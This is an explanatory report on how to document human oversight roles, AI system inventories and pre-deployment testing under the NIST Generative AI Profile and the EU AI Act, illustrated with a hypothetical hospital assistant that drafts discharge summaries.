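# Documenting human oversight, keeping system inventories and sharing pre-deployment test results under generative AI risk frameworks

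## What the frameworks are and how to read them

A risk management framework sets out how an organisation should decide who answers for a system, work out what could go wrong with it, test for those failures and act on the results. The organisation also keeps records so that an outsider can check whether it did the work. Since 2023, standards bodies, regulators and legislators have produced such guides and rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some deal specifically with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They differ considerably in how binding and how detailed they are, but they call for much of the same paperwork: a record of who oversees each system, a list of the organisation's systems, and test results shared with whoever decides whether a system goes into use.

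The two central American texts come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and have similar titles. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or the Framework, covers AI of every kind. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, is usually called the Profile. In NIST's vocabulary, a profile applies the general Framework to one setting, application or technology.

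A hypothetical hospital group has built an assistant on a language model rented from an outside company. The assistant reads a patient's notes and drafts the discharge summary, the letter that gives the patient's own doctor the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to continue. It drafts 8,000 summaries a month, and a clinician reads and signs each one before it goes out.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and the hospital needs to consider both. If one draft in a thousand contained a wrong dose, the assistant would produce eight such drafts a month. Whether the group can tolerate that depends on the drugs involved and how many of the eight the signing clinician catches.

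### Why generative AI got its own document

In 2023, the Framework already covered systems like the hospital's assistant. NIST wrote the Profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that year, directed the Commerce Department to develop a generative AI companion to the Framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Profile remained in place. There were also technical reasons for a separate document, and the hospital's assistant illustrates most of them.

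A conventional hospital model might estimate the chance that a patient returns within thirty days, and a statistician can compare a thousand of its estimates with what happened to the patients. A generated discharge summary has no single correct version to compare it with, and it can be wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance. NIST calls the typical failure confabulation, meaning that the system confidently presents content that is false or departs from the source material. NIST traces this to the way the models work. They produce text by predicting the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, so a likely sentence can still be false. In one of NIST's examples, which is very close to the hospital's case, a confabulated summary of patient information leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment.

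The same model can also do many jobs. A model that drafts discharge summaries could answer patients' questions or translate leaflets, and the hospital might have to change little more than the model's instructions. Test results for one of these jobs are weak evidence of how well the model does the others. NIST therefore made the Profile "cross-sectoral", meaning it covers activities common to many industries, such as using language models or buying AI from suppliers, and leaves readers to work out how it applies to their particular use.

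Large models are hard to train, so many organisations build on a small number of them. The hospital group rents its model and did not choose the training data, which may be too large for people to vet. When a summary is wrong, the group may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the model, in its own instructions or in the software that fetches the notes. NIST covers this problem under "Value Chain and Component Integration". Heavy reuse also leads to what NIST calls algorithmic monoculture, where organisations that rely on the same model can all suffer the same failure at once.

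Confabulation and the value chain are two of the twelve risks in the Profile. The others range from help with making biological weapons to breaches of privacy. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", covers cases such as a clinician who stops reading closely after several hundred good drafts. The list has limits that matter more now than in July 2024. NIST included only risks that had evidence behind them at the time, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The public working group that advised the agency also kept to four subjects: governance, content provenance (tracing where material comes from), testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. As a result, the Profile covers records and testing well but has much less on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text.

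### Four functions and a numbering system

The Framework's core has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, its lines of responsibility and how much risk it will accept. The other three apply to particular systems at particular stages. Mapping the hospital's assistant means establishing what it is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring it means testing and monitoring it, which NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Managing it means acting on the findings, for example by fixing a fault, restricting the assistant to certain wards or switching it off.

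Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories that briefly describe desired outcomes. Govern 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". For each subcategory it covers, the Profile has a table of numbered suggested actions, each a single step that an organisation may take.

A typical action number is GV-1.6-003. "GV" stands for Govern (the other prefixes are MP, MS and MG), "1.6" is the subcategory on inventories, and "003" marks the third action in that table. The action itself appears beside the number, and in this case is a list of facts to consider recording about each generative system. Another column lists the risks the action addresses, here five of the twelve, including Data Privacy and Human-AI Configuration. A line at the foot of the table lists the kinds of work concerned, which for Govern 1.6 is just "Governance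 and Oversight". The order of the numbers does not indicate importance.

Somebody who works only from the Profile, though, will miss subcategories that still matter for generative AI. Its tables go straight from Govern 2.1 to Govern 3.2, because NIST concentrated on the working group's four subjects and left other subcategories for later. NIST encourages organisations to use the Framework and its Playbook, a companion collection of suggestions, alongside the Profile.

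The suggested actions are all voluntary, and NIST has no power to punish an organisation that ignores them. They can be mistaken for orders because most begin with an imperative verb ("Establish", "Define", "Maintain").

According to NIST, "Not every suggested action applies to every AI Actor". An AI actor is any person or organisation with an active part in building, testing, deploying, running or overseeing an AI system. The main division is between developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who put it to use. Action GV-1.3-003, which concerns a plan to test highly capable models for misuse in weapons-making and cyberattacks, applies to the company that trained the hospital's model. The inventory actions apply to the hospital. The hospital group deploys another organisation's model but also developed the assistant built around it, so it has to read the actions for both roles.

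NIST leaves each organisation to decide which of the Profile's actions to adopt, so a clinic with one AI tool and a bank with hundreds can use the same document. But a reader learns almost nothing from the statement "we follow the NIST Profile" alone, because two hospitals could both say it in good faith and have hardly an action in common. An outsider can check the claim only once the organisation has listed the actions it adopted and the ones it set aside, with reasons.

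### How binding each document is

The Profile and the documents that organisations use alongside it can be ranked roughly by how binding they are. Voluntary guidance, which includes the Profile and the Framework, is the least binding. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in that organisation's database of AI policies, describes the Framework as non-binding. Certifiable standards come next. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. Adoption is generally a choice, but an organisation that adopts the standard can have an outside auditor certify that it meets the requirements. Supervisory guidance carries more weight because examiners read it. The OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks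 in the United States, wrote a framework for the examiners who assess how banks use AI, chiefly generative AI and agents. Its language is mostly "may" and "could", but a bank that disregards it will eventually be assessed by an examiner who takes it into account. Law is the most binding. The EU AI Act, a European regulation of 2024, places duties on developers and deployers according to the risk of the system and backs them with fines. A document can also become more binding, for instance when a contract requires a supplier to follow voluntary guidance.

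### Revision and renaming since 2025

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the Framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST put a notice above the online text that a revision was in progress. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. As of December 2026, version 1.0 is therefore still the latest final version, and version 2.0 is a proposal. NIST presented the draft as the successor to the Framework, so the July 2024 Profile is still the text to work from.

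The four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, look likely to survive, since they still appear in the illustration accompanying the announcement. The numbering is less certain. If NIST moves or drops subcategories in version 2.0, action numbers in the old Profile will no longer match the framework, so an organisation that cites GV-1.6-003 in its policies would do well to add the date of the edition. The Action Plan's list relates to three of the Profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) but does not mention oversight roles, inventories, testing or release decisions. A future Profile could plausibly drop some risks and keep its record-keeping nearly intact, but that is a guess until NIST revises it.

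The "SI" in the draft's title reflects a change in federal government terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government now prefers the new term in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Existing laws keep their wording, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). A State Department cable applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026). The order also gave the president's science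 adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The federal term "superintelligence" (SI) will mislead anyone who knows the word from elsewhere. Researchers generally use it for an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, but the federal term covers the same systems that "AI" previously covered. The OCC defines SI as the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and this added phrase doesn't bring in any more systems. In a federal document from late 2026, the hospital's drafting assistant is therefore an SI system.

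NIST now uses both the old and new names. It retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) within a day of the order, while the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". By November, NIST was also using the new term for events that predated the order. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop held in May, more than four months before the order. Anyone looking for federal guidance should search for both the old and new terms.

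### Four records and decisions

For the hospital group, much of the work of putting the Profile into practice is producing four things: a human oversight role, an inventory entry, a test report and a release approval. The human oversight role is a named position with stated duties and powers to watch, correct or stop the assistant. Records of oversight can lack these details. The OCC, for example, disclosed that AI had helped to prepare its framework for examiners and that "a human" had reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it did not identify the person's position or powers. The inventory entry is the assistant's record in the group's register of AI systems. The test report brings the results of TEVV to the people who decide on release. Release approval is their decision to allow, limit, delay or refuse the assistant, or a new version of it, before it goes into use. The group has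 to define the oversight role before it can complete the inventory entry, because NIST lists oversight roles and responsibilities among the facts that belong there.

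## Human oversight roles: what must be written down, and whether it works

The board of the hospital group, the clinician who signs a discharge summary and an outside team that tests the assistant could each claim to provide human oversight, but they do very different work. The board provides management oversight. It decides whether to use the assistant, how much to spend on checking it and how much risk to accept, but its members may never see a discharge summary. The clinician supervises outputs by reading what the assistant has drafted and then correcting, rejecting or signing it. The outside team does independent evaluation. It runs the assistant on test cases and reports the results, but it isn't responsible for any particular patient's discharge summary.

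A hospital could therefore promise "human oversight" quite truthfully, on the strength of a committee that meets every quarter, while nobody reads the drafts.

Supervision of outputs has two common forms. *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide from New Zealand's AI Forum, distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision before anyone acts on it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. The hospital's signing clinicians are in the loop. If the group also appoints someone to watch for patterns across all 8,000 drafts, with the means to intervene, that person is on the loop. US bank examiners use the same two terms, which have their own section in the OCC framework.

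### What NIST suggests for each kind of oversight

Action GV-4.1-003 in the Profile, on policies for "oversight functions", covers management oversight. NIST gives senior leadership, legal and compliance as examples, and wants them involved from when an organisation frames the problem until it retires the system. Govern 2.3 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the Framework's subcategories, makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. In the Playbook, NIST adds that a board could set up an AI risk committee, and that leaders should delegate the power and resources for managing risk to each level of management. None of these provisions requires anyone to review a draft.

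The main action on independent evaluation is GV-3.2-001, which suggests backing up oversight with independent assessments whose type and rigour match the risk. Measure 1.3 in the Framework calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. Under MS-1.3-003, the organisation should verify that whoever runs a structured feedback exercise did not help develop the same model. One such exercise is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

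Govern 2.1 describes an organisation that documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk and makes them clear to everyone. But the Profile's five actions under it mostly concern incidents rather than the supervision of outputs, so the hospital group could adopt all five without deciding who checks a draft. The actions cover who tells outsiders about incidents and performance, who joins the response team for a given type of incident, whether the responders have the right skills, when to involve national security professionals, and how to protect whistleblowers.

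Govern 3.2 comes closer. It calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for human-AI configurations, which is NIST's term for the ways in which people and AI systems work together. Besides the independent evaluations of GV-3.2-001, the Profile has four actions here:

- GV-3.2-002 suggests adjusting roles across the life of a large or complex system, from engineering and testing to content moderation and incident response.
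- GV-3.2-003 concerns acceptable use, including the kinds of query a system should refuse. The hospital might let the assistant summarise the medicines in the notes but not recommend a new one.
- GV-3.2-004 concerns feedback from users, with thorough instructions and any means of recourse. A clinician needs a way to report a bad draft as well as fix it.
- GV-3.2-005 suggests threat modelling, which means working out in advance how somebody could attack or misuse the system, for instance through instructions hidden in a referral letter that the assistant reads.

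*Human Oversight for Generative AI*, tagcai's commentary for directors, lawyers and insurers, says these five actions make oversight easier to test. That seems right for the arrangements around the reviewer, but none of the actions calls for an organisation to write down what tagcai says the reviewer needs (information, authority, time, competence and organisational support). NIST also lists "AI Design" as the only kind of work relevant to the Govern 3.2 table, which could lead the people who run a system day to day to skip the table.

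The Map function has two more items on the subject. Map 3.4 covers the proficiency of operators and practitioners, and the Profile lists six actions for it. Three are largely about whether people understand where content came from. The other three are more useful to the hospital. MP-3.4-004 separates tests of human proficiency from tests of the system, MP-3.4-005 tracks how people and system perform together, and MP-3.4-006 involves users in testing, including for crises. The separation in MP-3.4-004 matters in practice because the hospital could know that the assistant gets 98% of its drafts right and still not know whether a clinician would notice what is wrong with the other 2%.

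Map 3.5 of the Framework calls for organisations to define, assess and document human oversight processes. It is one of the subcategories that NIST left for later, so the Profile has no table for it and goes from Map 3.4 to Map 4.1.

Organisations have to consult the Playbook for actions on the oversight process. NIST suggests there that they identify which features of a system need human oversight, train the people who will provide it, evaluate whether the oversight is valid and reliable, and retest it after any extensive change. NIST calls it vital to evaluate the oversight procedure before deployment in high-stakes settings, so the hospital should test its reviewers as well as its assistant.

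### Competence, training and authority in European law

The EU AI Act is more specific about the person overseeing the system. It imposes oversight duties only for high-risk systems and divides those duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the developer's share. A developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

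- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produced;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A hospital could hardly comply if the only person able to suspend the assistant were away.

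The deployer duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation, amended the Act in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system, according to the online edition of *Article 26*. Whether a drafting assistant would count as high-risk depends partly on whether it qualifies as a medical device.

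Competence, training and authority make a good test of an oversight role even where the Act doesn't apply. Govern 2 in NIST's Framework has similar wording, "empowered, responsible, and trained", but it refers to risk management in general and not to the person reading the output. Neither text explicitly mentions time, which under the European rule would have to count as "necessary support".

### The role record

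In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cover much of what the official texts leave out. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also offer a template for documenting oversight, which they tried out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics.

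Combining their template with the European duties gives a record with eight fields. The first is the position, because oversight doesn't happen unless somebody assigns it. Each position should have its own duty. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for the hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. The EU rule on remote biometric identification addresses this risk by generally requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before a deployer acts on it.

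The powers come next, in plain verbs such as edit, reject, pause and switch off. The trigger is whatever obliges the overseer to use them. "If concerned" is too vague to be a trigger, because two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same drafts were concerning. The information field lists what the overseer can see, and the competence field covers professional knowledge and training on this system. The escalation route gives the next person to contact and how quickly to contact them. None of these texts separately requires a deputy, but one person can't be at work for all 8,000 drafts a month, which average about eleven an hour, day and night.

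A fictional role is easiest to spot from the time field. If a clinician needs four minutes to check a draft summary, checking 8,000 a month takes about 533 hours. That is full-time work for about three and a half people at 150 hours a month each, so a record that names the medical director as the reviewer of every summary can't be true. If 200 clinicians share the work, each can feasibly check 40 summaries a month, which takes two hours and forty minutes.

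Sharing the work creates another problem, though. At one wrong dose per thousand drafts, eight wrong doses a month are scattered among 200 clinicians. Most clinicians see none, those who do probably see one, and nobody sees a pattern. The hospital therefore needs a second position that looks across all the drafts. With invented but plausible figures, the two records might look like this:

| Field | Signing clinician (in the loop) | Clinical safety lead (on the loop) |
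|---|---|---|
| Position | The clinician discharging the patient; about 200 people | One senior clinician from outside the team that built the assistant |
| Powers | Edit or reject a draft; write the summary by hand | Switch the assistant off for one ward or the whole group; recall letters for checking |
| Trigger | Any diagnosis, medicine, dose or follow-up that is missing or doesn't match the notes | Three wrong doses with the same cause, or one that reached a patient |
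| Information seen | The draft beside the notes and the current prescriptions | All corrections and rejections; complaints from patients' own doctors; 200 signed summaries a month, with notes |
| Time allowed | 4 minutes a draft, and no more than 15 drafts a shift | 40 hours a month |
| Competence | Qualified in the specialty; has passed a test on drafts with planted errors | The same, plus training in the assistant's known faults and in sampling |
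| Deputy | The on-call clinician for the ward | A second senior clinician, covering nights and weekends |
| Escalation route | Safety lead or deputy, by phone, in the same shift | Medical director within an hour; then the supplier of the model |

Writing the record this way lets someone find out if it's wrong. If the computer logs show that clinicians typically sign after forty seconds, the entry for time is false, and the hospital has to change either the practice or the record. The same logs wouldn't disprove a sentence such as "a human reviews all outputs". The completed record then goes into the assistant's inventory entry.

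### Hard cases

Suppose the group asks a discharge coordinator to read every draft and flag problems, while only the IT department can change or block a letter. The coordinator is monitoring the system, which is a recognised part of oversight. But if letters go out at eight in the evening and the IT department leaves at six, nobody can stop a letter flagged after six. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and the coordinator is a clear example. The group can either give the coordinator the power to hold a letter or record the role as reporting only and name someone else who can act in time.

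However, not every reviewer needs to be able to switch the system off. A clinician who can reject any draft before signing it has enough control over that patient's letter. The clinician can't stop the assistant from drafting the next thousand letters, but a quick route to the safety lead makes up for that.

A developer who oversees their own work is a less clear-cut case. The engineer who wrote the assistant's instructions probably knows better than anyone where it is likely to fail, and should be involved in monitoring it for that reason. Gaube and colleagues include developers in "systemic oversight", which means watching for faults across many cases and redesigning the system in response. But the engineer may dismiss an odd draft as a harmless quirk, and has an interest in keeping the assistant in use. NIST's separation rules in Measure 1.3 and MS-1.3-003 apply to assessments and feedback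 exercises, not to daily monitoring. So the engineer can reasonably hold an oversight role, including the power to switch the assistant off, but should not be the only person who decides that it stays on. The hospital also can't count the engineer's checks as independent evaluation.

The signing clinicians have a milder version of the same conflict, since they both use and oversee the assistant. NIST advises organisations in the Playbook to clarify the difference between overseers and users. Gaube and colleagues treat these as roles that one person can combine, and give a radiologist as an example. The combination is hard to avoid for discharge summaries, because the clinician who knows the patient is the best person to check the summary. But the conflict is a reason to have somebody else assess how well the clinicians check the summaries.

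The role becomes much harder to define once the system acts instead of drafting. Suppose the group extends the assistant so that, when a clinician signs a summary, it also sends prescriptions to the pharmacy, books appointments and messages patients. After a busy morning round, it might carry out 300 actions in a minute. A person who needs fifteen seconds to check each action would take 75 minutes to check them all. The group might record this as "human on the loop", but the person would spend most of that time reviewing actions the system had already taken, and a stop button couldn't recall messages already sent. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several models or agents interact.

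The hospital can respond by changing what the person oversees. A clinician could approve the few actions that are hard to undo, such as a new prescription. For the rest, the overseer could set limits on the number and type of actions, and software could halt the agent when it exceeds them. The overseer would then deal with the halt. This is real oversight, but the hospital should record that the person oversees the limits and not each of these actions.

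### The objection that oversight moves the blame

All of this assumes that a person with enough time and power will catch errors. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

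The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer in this situation a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. NIST lists both Elish's paper and Green's among the references for Govern 3.2 in the Playbook, so the agency knew of the criticism when it recommended oversight roles.

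At the hospital, the supplier's contract and the board's policy both say that a clinician must check every draft. If a wrong dose gets through, the supplier and the board can both point to the clinician's signature. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which studied AI summaries of patient records in actual use, makes the physician responsible for verifying them "in the technology's current state". That may be the only workable rule for now, but it makes the physician answerable for errors that somebody else's product introduced.

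Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which score people or recommend decisions about them. A discharge summary is easier to oversee in one respect, because the clinician knows the patient and could have written it unaided. Whether that is enough depends on how well people check this kind of output.

### How well people check AI output

The closest evidence on how many problems human reviewers would need to catch comes from a Dutch academic hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries collected in April 2025, each with one written by a physician and one by a language model. Eight clinicians scored them without knowing which was which. The two scored about equally on correctness. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete, scoring 4.5 on completeness against the physicians' 5 on a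 five-point scale. Both reviewers of a summary trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They partly trusted another 11.6% of the model's summaries and rejected 3.1%.

If the hospital group's assistant did equally well, its clinicians ought to reject about 250 drafts a month and have doubts about another 930. They would also have doubts about some summaries written by people, so the fair benchmark is 95.5%, not 100%. The Dutch reviewers were well placed to find faults because their task was to score the text, and it wasn't labelled as computer-written. The study measured the quality of the summaries, and a clinician at the end of a shift may notice fewer faults than the reviewers did.

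The kind of error matters as well. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries. The comments were mostly positive, but when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing and confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, clinicians found eleven errors in the AI's summaries and labelled only one as a hallucination. In that case, the summary said that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose,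 and the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The raters also found errors in the clinician-written summaries.

The sentence about the diabetes drug reads well, so a reviewer can only catch the error, or anything the assistant has left out, by opening the patient's record. This is why the information field in the role record includes the notes, and why four minutes may not be enough for a patient with a long stay.

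Other experiments looked at what people do once they have seen the machine's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants chose between two possible answers to a question, consulted a language model and then revised their estimates. They moved towards the model's answer, and there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model by itself. Participants who were shown the model's arguments for both answers moved less, by 1.07 in log-odds against 1.60 for the others. If these are natural logarithms, the odds they gave to the model's answer roughly tripled instead of rising fivefold. But their accuracy didn't detectably improve. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better model would make fewer errors, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them.

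The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The most alarming numbers come from studies of medical images, which involve no generated text. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but the share for very experienced readers still fell from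 82.3% to 45.5%.

A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In only 67 of 560 assessments with AI support did they move their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgment and 38 replaced a correct one with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, the share of wrong suggestions that misled an expert must be higher. Time pressure left the rate about the same but made the resulting errors larger.

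There is also evidence that experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the others paid online workers, who had an incentive to click through quickly, to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence of bias was much weaker.

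This is a fair point, and it favours clinicians who know their patients. But it doesn't invalidate the mammogram result, where qualified radiologists did something very close to their normal job, although with a simulated AI that was wrong unusually often. Green's claim that people can't do the work at all looks too strong for the hospital's case, but the evidence doesn't support a policy that assumes they can. None of these studies planted errors in discharge summaries and counted how many a working clinician caught, which is the number the hospital most needs.

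### Making the reviewer more effective

Training is the usual answer to automation bias, and its timing seems to matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people form their habits with a system early, and accurate expectations of how it performs may help. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten good suggestions before the first bad one. A hospital that introduces its assistant by showing staff ten excellent summaries does much the same. It would do better to include some bad summaries in the first training session.

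*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that over-rely on software tools, summarises earlier research on people's over-reliance on AI. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make it worse, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Writing the whole summary first would defeat the purpose of the assistant, but the clinician could list the patient's medicines and doses before opening the draft. The software could link each dose in the draft to the line in the notes that it came from. Correcting a dose should take no more clicks than accepting it.

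Limits on workload are harder to defend because they reduce the time saved. If managers cut the checking time from four minutes to one, the monthly total falls from 533 hours to 133, and the hospital appears to have gained 400 hours of clinicians' time. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar point about content moderation, where overseers "are on a tight schedule". A cap such as fifteen drafts a shift only works if the hospital has someone else to handle any further drafts.

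The hospital also needs to find out whether its oversight is working. In MS-4.2-004, NIST suggests that organisations monitor and document when people override a system. The stated purpose is only to see whether the overrides are linked to problems with content provenance, but the same log can help the hospital judge its reviewers. It should record the type of error, since a raw total counts a changed comma the same as a changed dose. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has a ready-made form for this, in which the treating physician sorts errors in AI-written discharge documents into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions.

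An override rate is easy to misread, though. Leaving aside unnecessary changes, the share of drafts that clinicians correct equals the share with errors multiplied by the share of those errors that they catch:

corrections = error rate × catch rate

Suppose the clinicians correct 2% of drafts, or 160 a month. The log would look the same whether 2% of drafts contain errors and the clinicians catch them all, or 10% contain errors and they catch one in five, in which case 640 faulty summaries go out every month.

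The safety lead can distinguish the two cases by checking a sample of 200 signed summaries, which would contain about 16 faulty summaries in the bad case and none in the good one. The sample is far too small for rare errors. If one summary in a thousand had a wrong dose and nobody caught any of them, the chance of finding even one in the sample would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The hospital can plant errors on purpose in practice drafts that are never used for real patients. If each of the 200 clinicians checks a set with ten wrong doses in it, the hospital gets 2,000 chances to see whether they notice. They will probably catch more errors than they would in normal work, since people look harder when they know it's a test. But the results are still direct evidence of whether oversight works, which outsiders otherwise struggle to get. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human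 Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement that oversight be effective.

It would also partly meet Green's objection. Green proposed relying on institutional oversight instead of individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it plans, and the public would then have to review and approve the justification. A private hospital group has no obvious equivalent of public review, but it can produce the evidence. If clinicians catch seven out of ten planted wrong doses, and the drafts contain eight wrong doses a month, two or three would still reach patients' doctors. The board then has to compare that with how often clinicians get doses wrong by hand and decide whether it is tolerable. If it isn't, the better remedy may be to have the software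 copy doses directly from the prescription record, so that the drafts contain fewer errors.

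## System inventories: what counts as a system and what each entry records

A hospital group can only appoint overseers for the AI systems it knows it has, and its system inventory is where it lists them.

Three other documents are easy to confuse with an inventory. A risk register lists things that could go wrong, how likely and how serious each is, and who is dealing with it. A model card is a developer's description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and weaknesses. A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software and their versions, so that engineers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

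Suppose the supplier of the hospital's model announces that one version sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. The model card describes that version in general, but the supplier wrote it without knowing how the hospital uses the model. The software bill of materials may list the component that calls the model, and the risk register probably mentions wrong doses. But the group needs the inventory to find out which of its systems use the faulty version, on which wards, and whom to phone about each.

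### What NIST suggests recording

Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory and for resources set "according to organizational risk priorities". An inventory takes staff time for as long as the organisation keeps it, but the resourcing requirement is easy to skip.

The Profile has three actions on system inventories. Under GV-1.6-001, an organisation lists its generative systems, adds them to its AI inventory and adjusts the inventory's requirements to account for the risks of generative AI. The hospital group therefore doesn't need a second register if it already has one for its conventional models.

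NIST's GV-1.6-002 suggests defining any exemptions for generative systems embedded in other software, such as a "rewrite this" button in a word processor, but leaves the choice of exemptions to the organisation. The hospital would do better to exempt features by the data they handle than by product name. It could exempt any embedded feature that never receives patient information and whose output stays out of patients' records. The rewrite button would then be exempt in the finance office but not on a ward where staff use it for letters about patients.

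US federal agencies have less freedom. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on their inventories, requires them to include both standalone AI and AI embedded in something else (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). Agencies that are unsure whether to report something should generally include it.

GV-1.6-003 suggests five kinds of information to consider for each generative system:

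- data provenance, meaning where data came from, with any versions, signatures or watermarks that help somebody trace it;
- known issues, from the organisation's own bug tracking and from public databases of AI incidents and software vulnerabilities;
- human oversight roles and responsibilities;
- special rights and considerations for intellectual property, licensed works, and personal, privileged, proprietary or sensitive data;
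- the underlying foundation models, their versions and their access modes, such as a supplier's online interface or a copy on the organisation's own computers.

These five items are in addition to "general model, governance, and risk information", which NIST doesn't itemise. An organisation that copied only the five into a spreadsheet would have no column for the system's purpose or who is responsible for it.

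GV-6.1-007 suggests keeping two lists, one of every third party with access to the organisation's content and one of approved generative AI technologies and service providers. Neither can replace the inventory. For example, the group might approve a supplier for translating leaflets, and the approved list wouldn't show that a ward had started sending it patients' notes. But the list of third parties could reveal a transcription company that nobody at the hospital thinks of as an AI supplier. GV-6.1-009 also suggests updating purchasing checks to cover products that rely on embedded generative AI, and purchasing is a good time to identify them.

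### What to count

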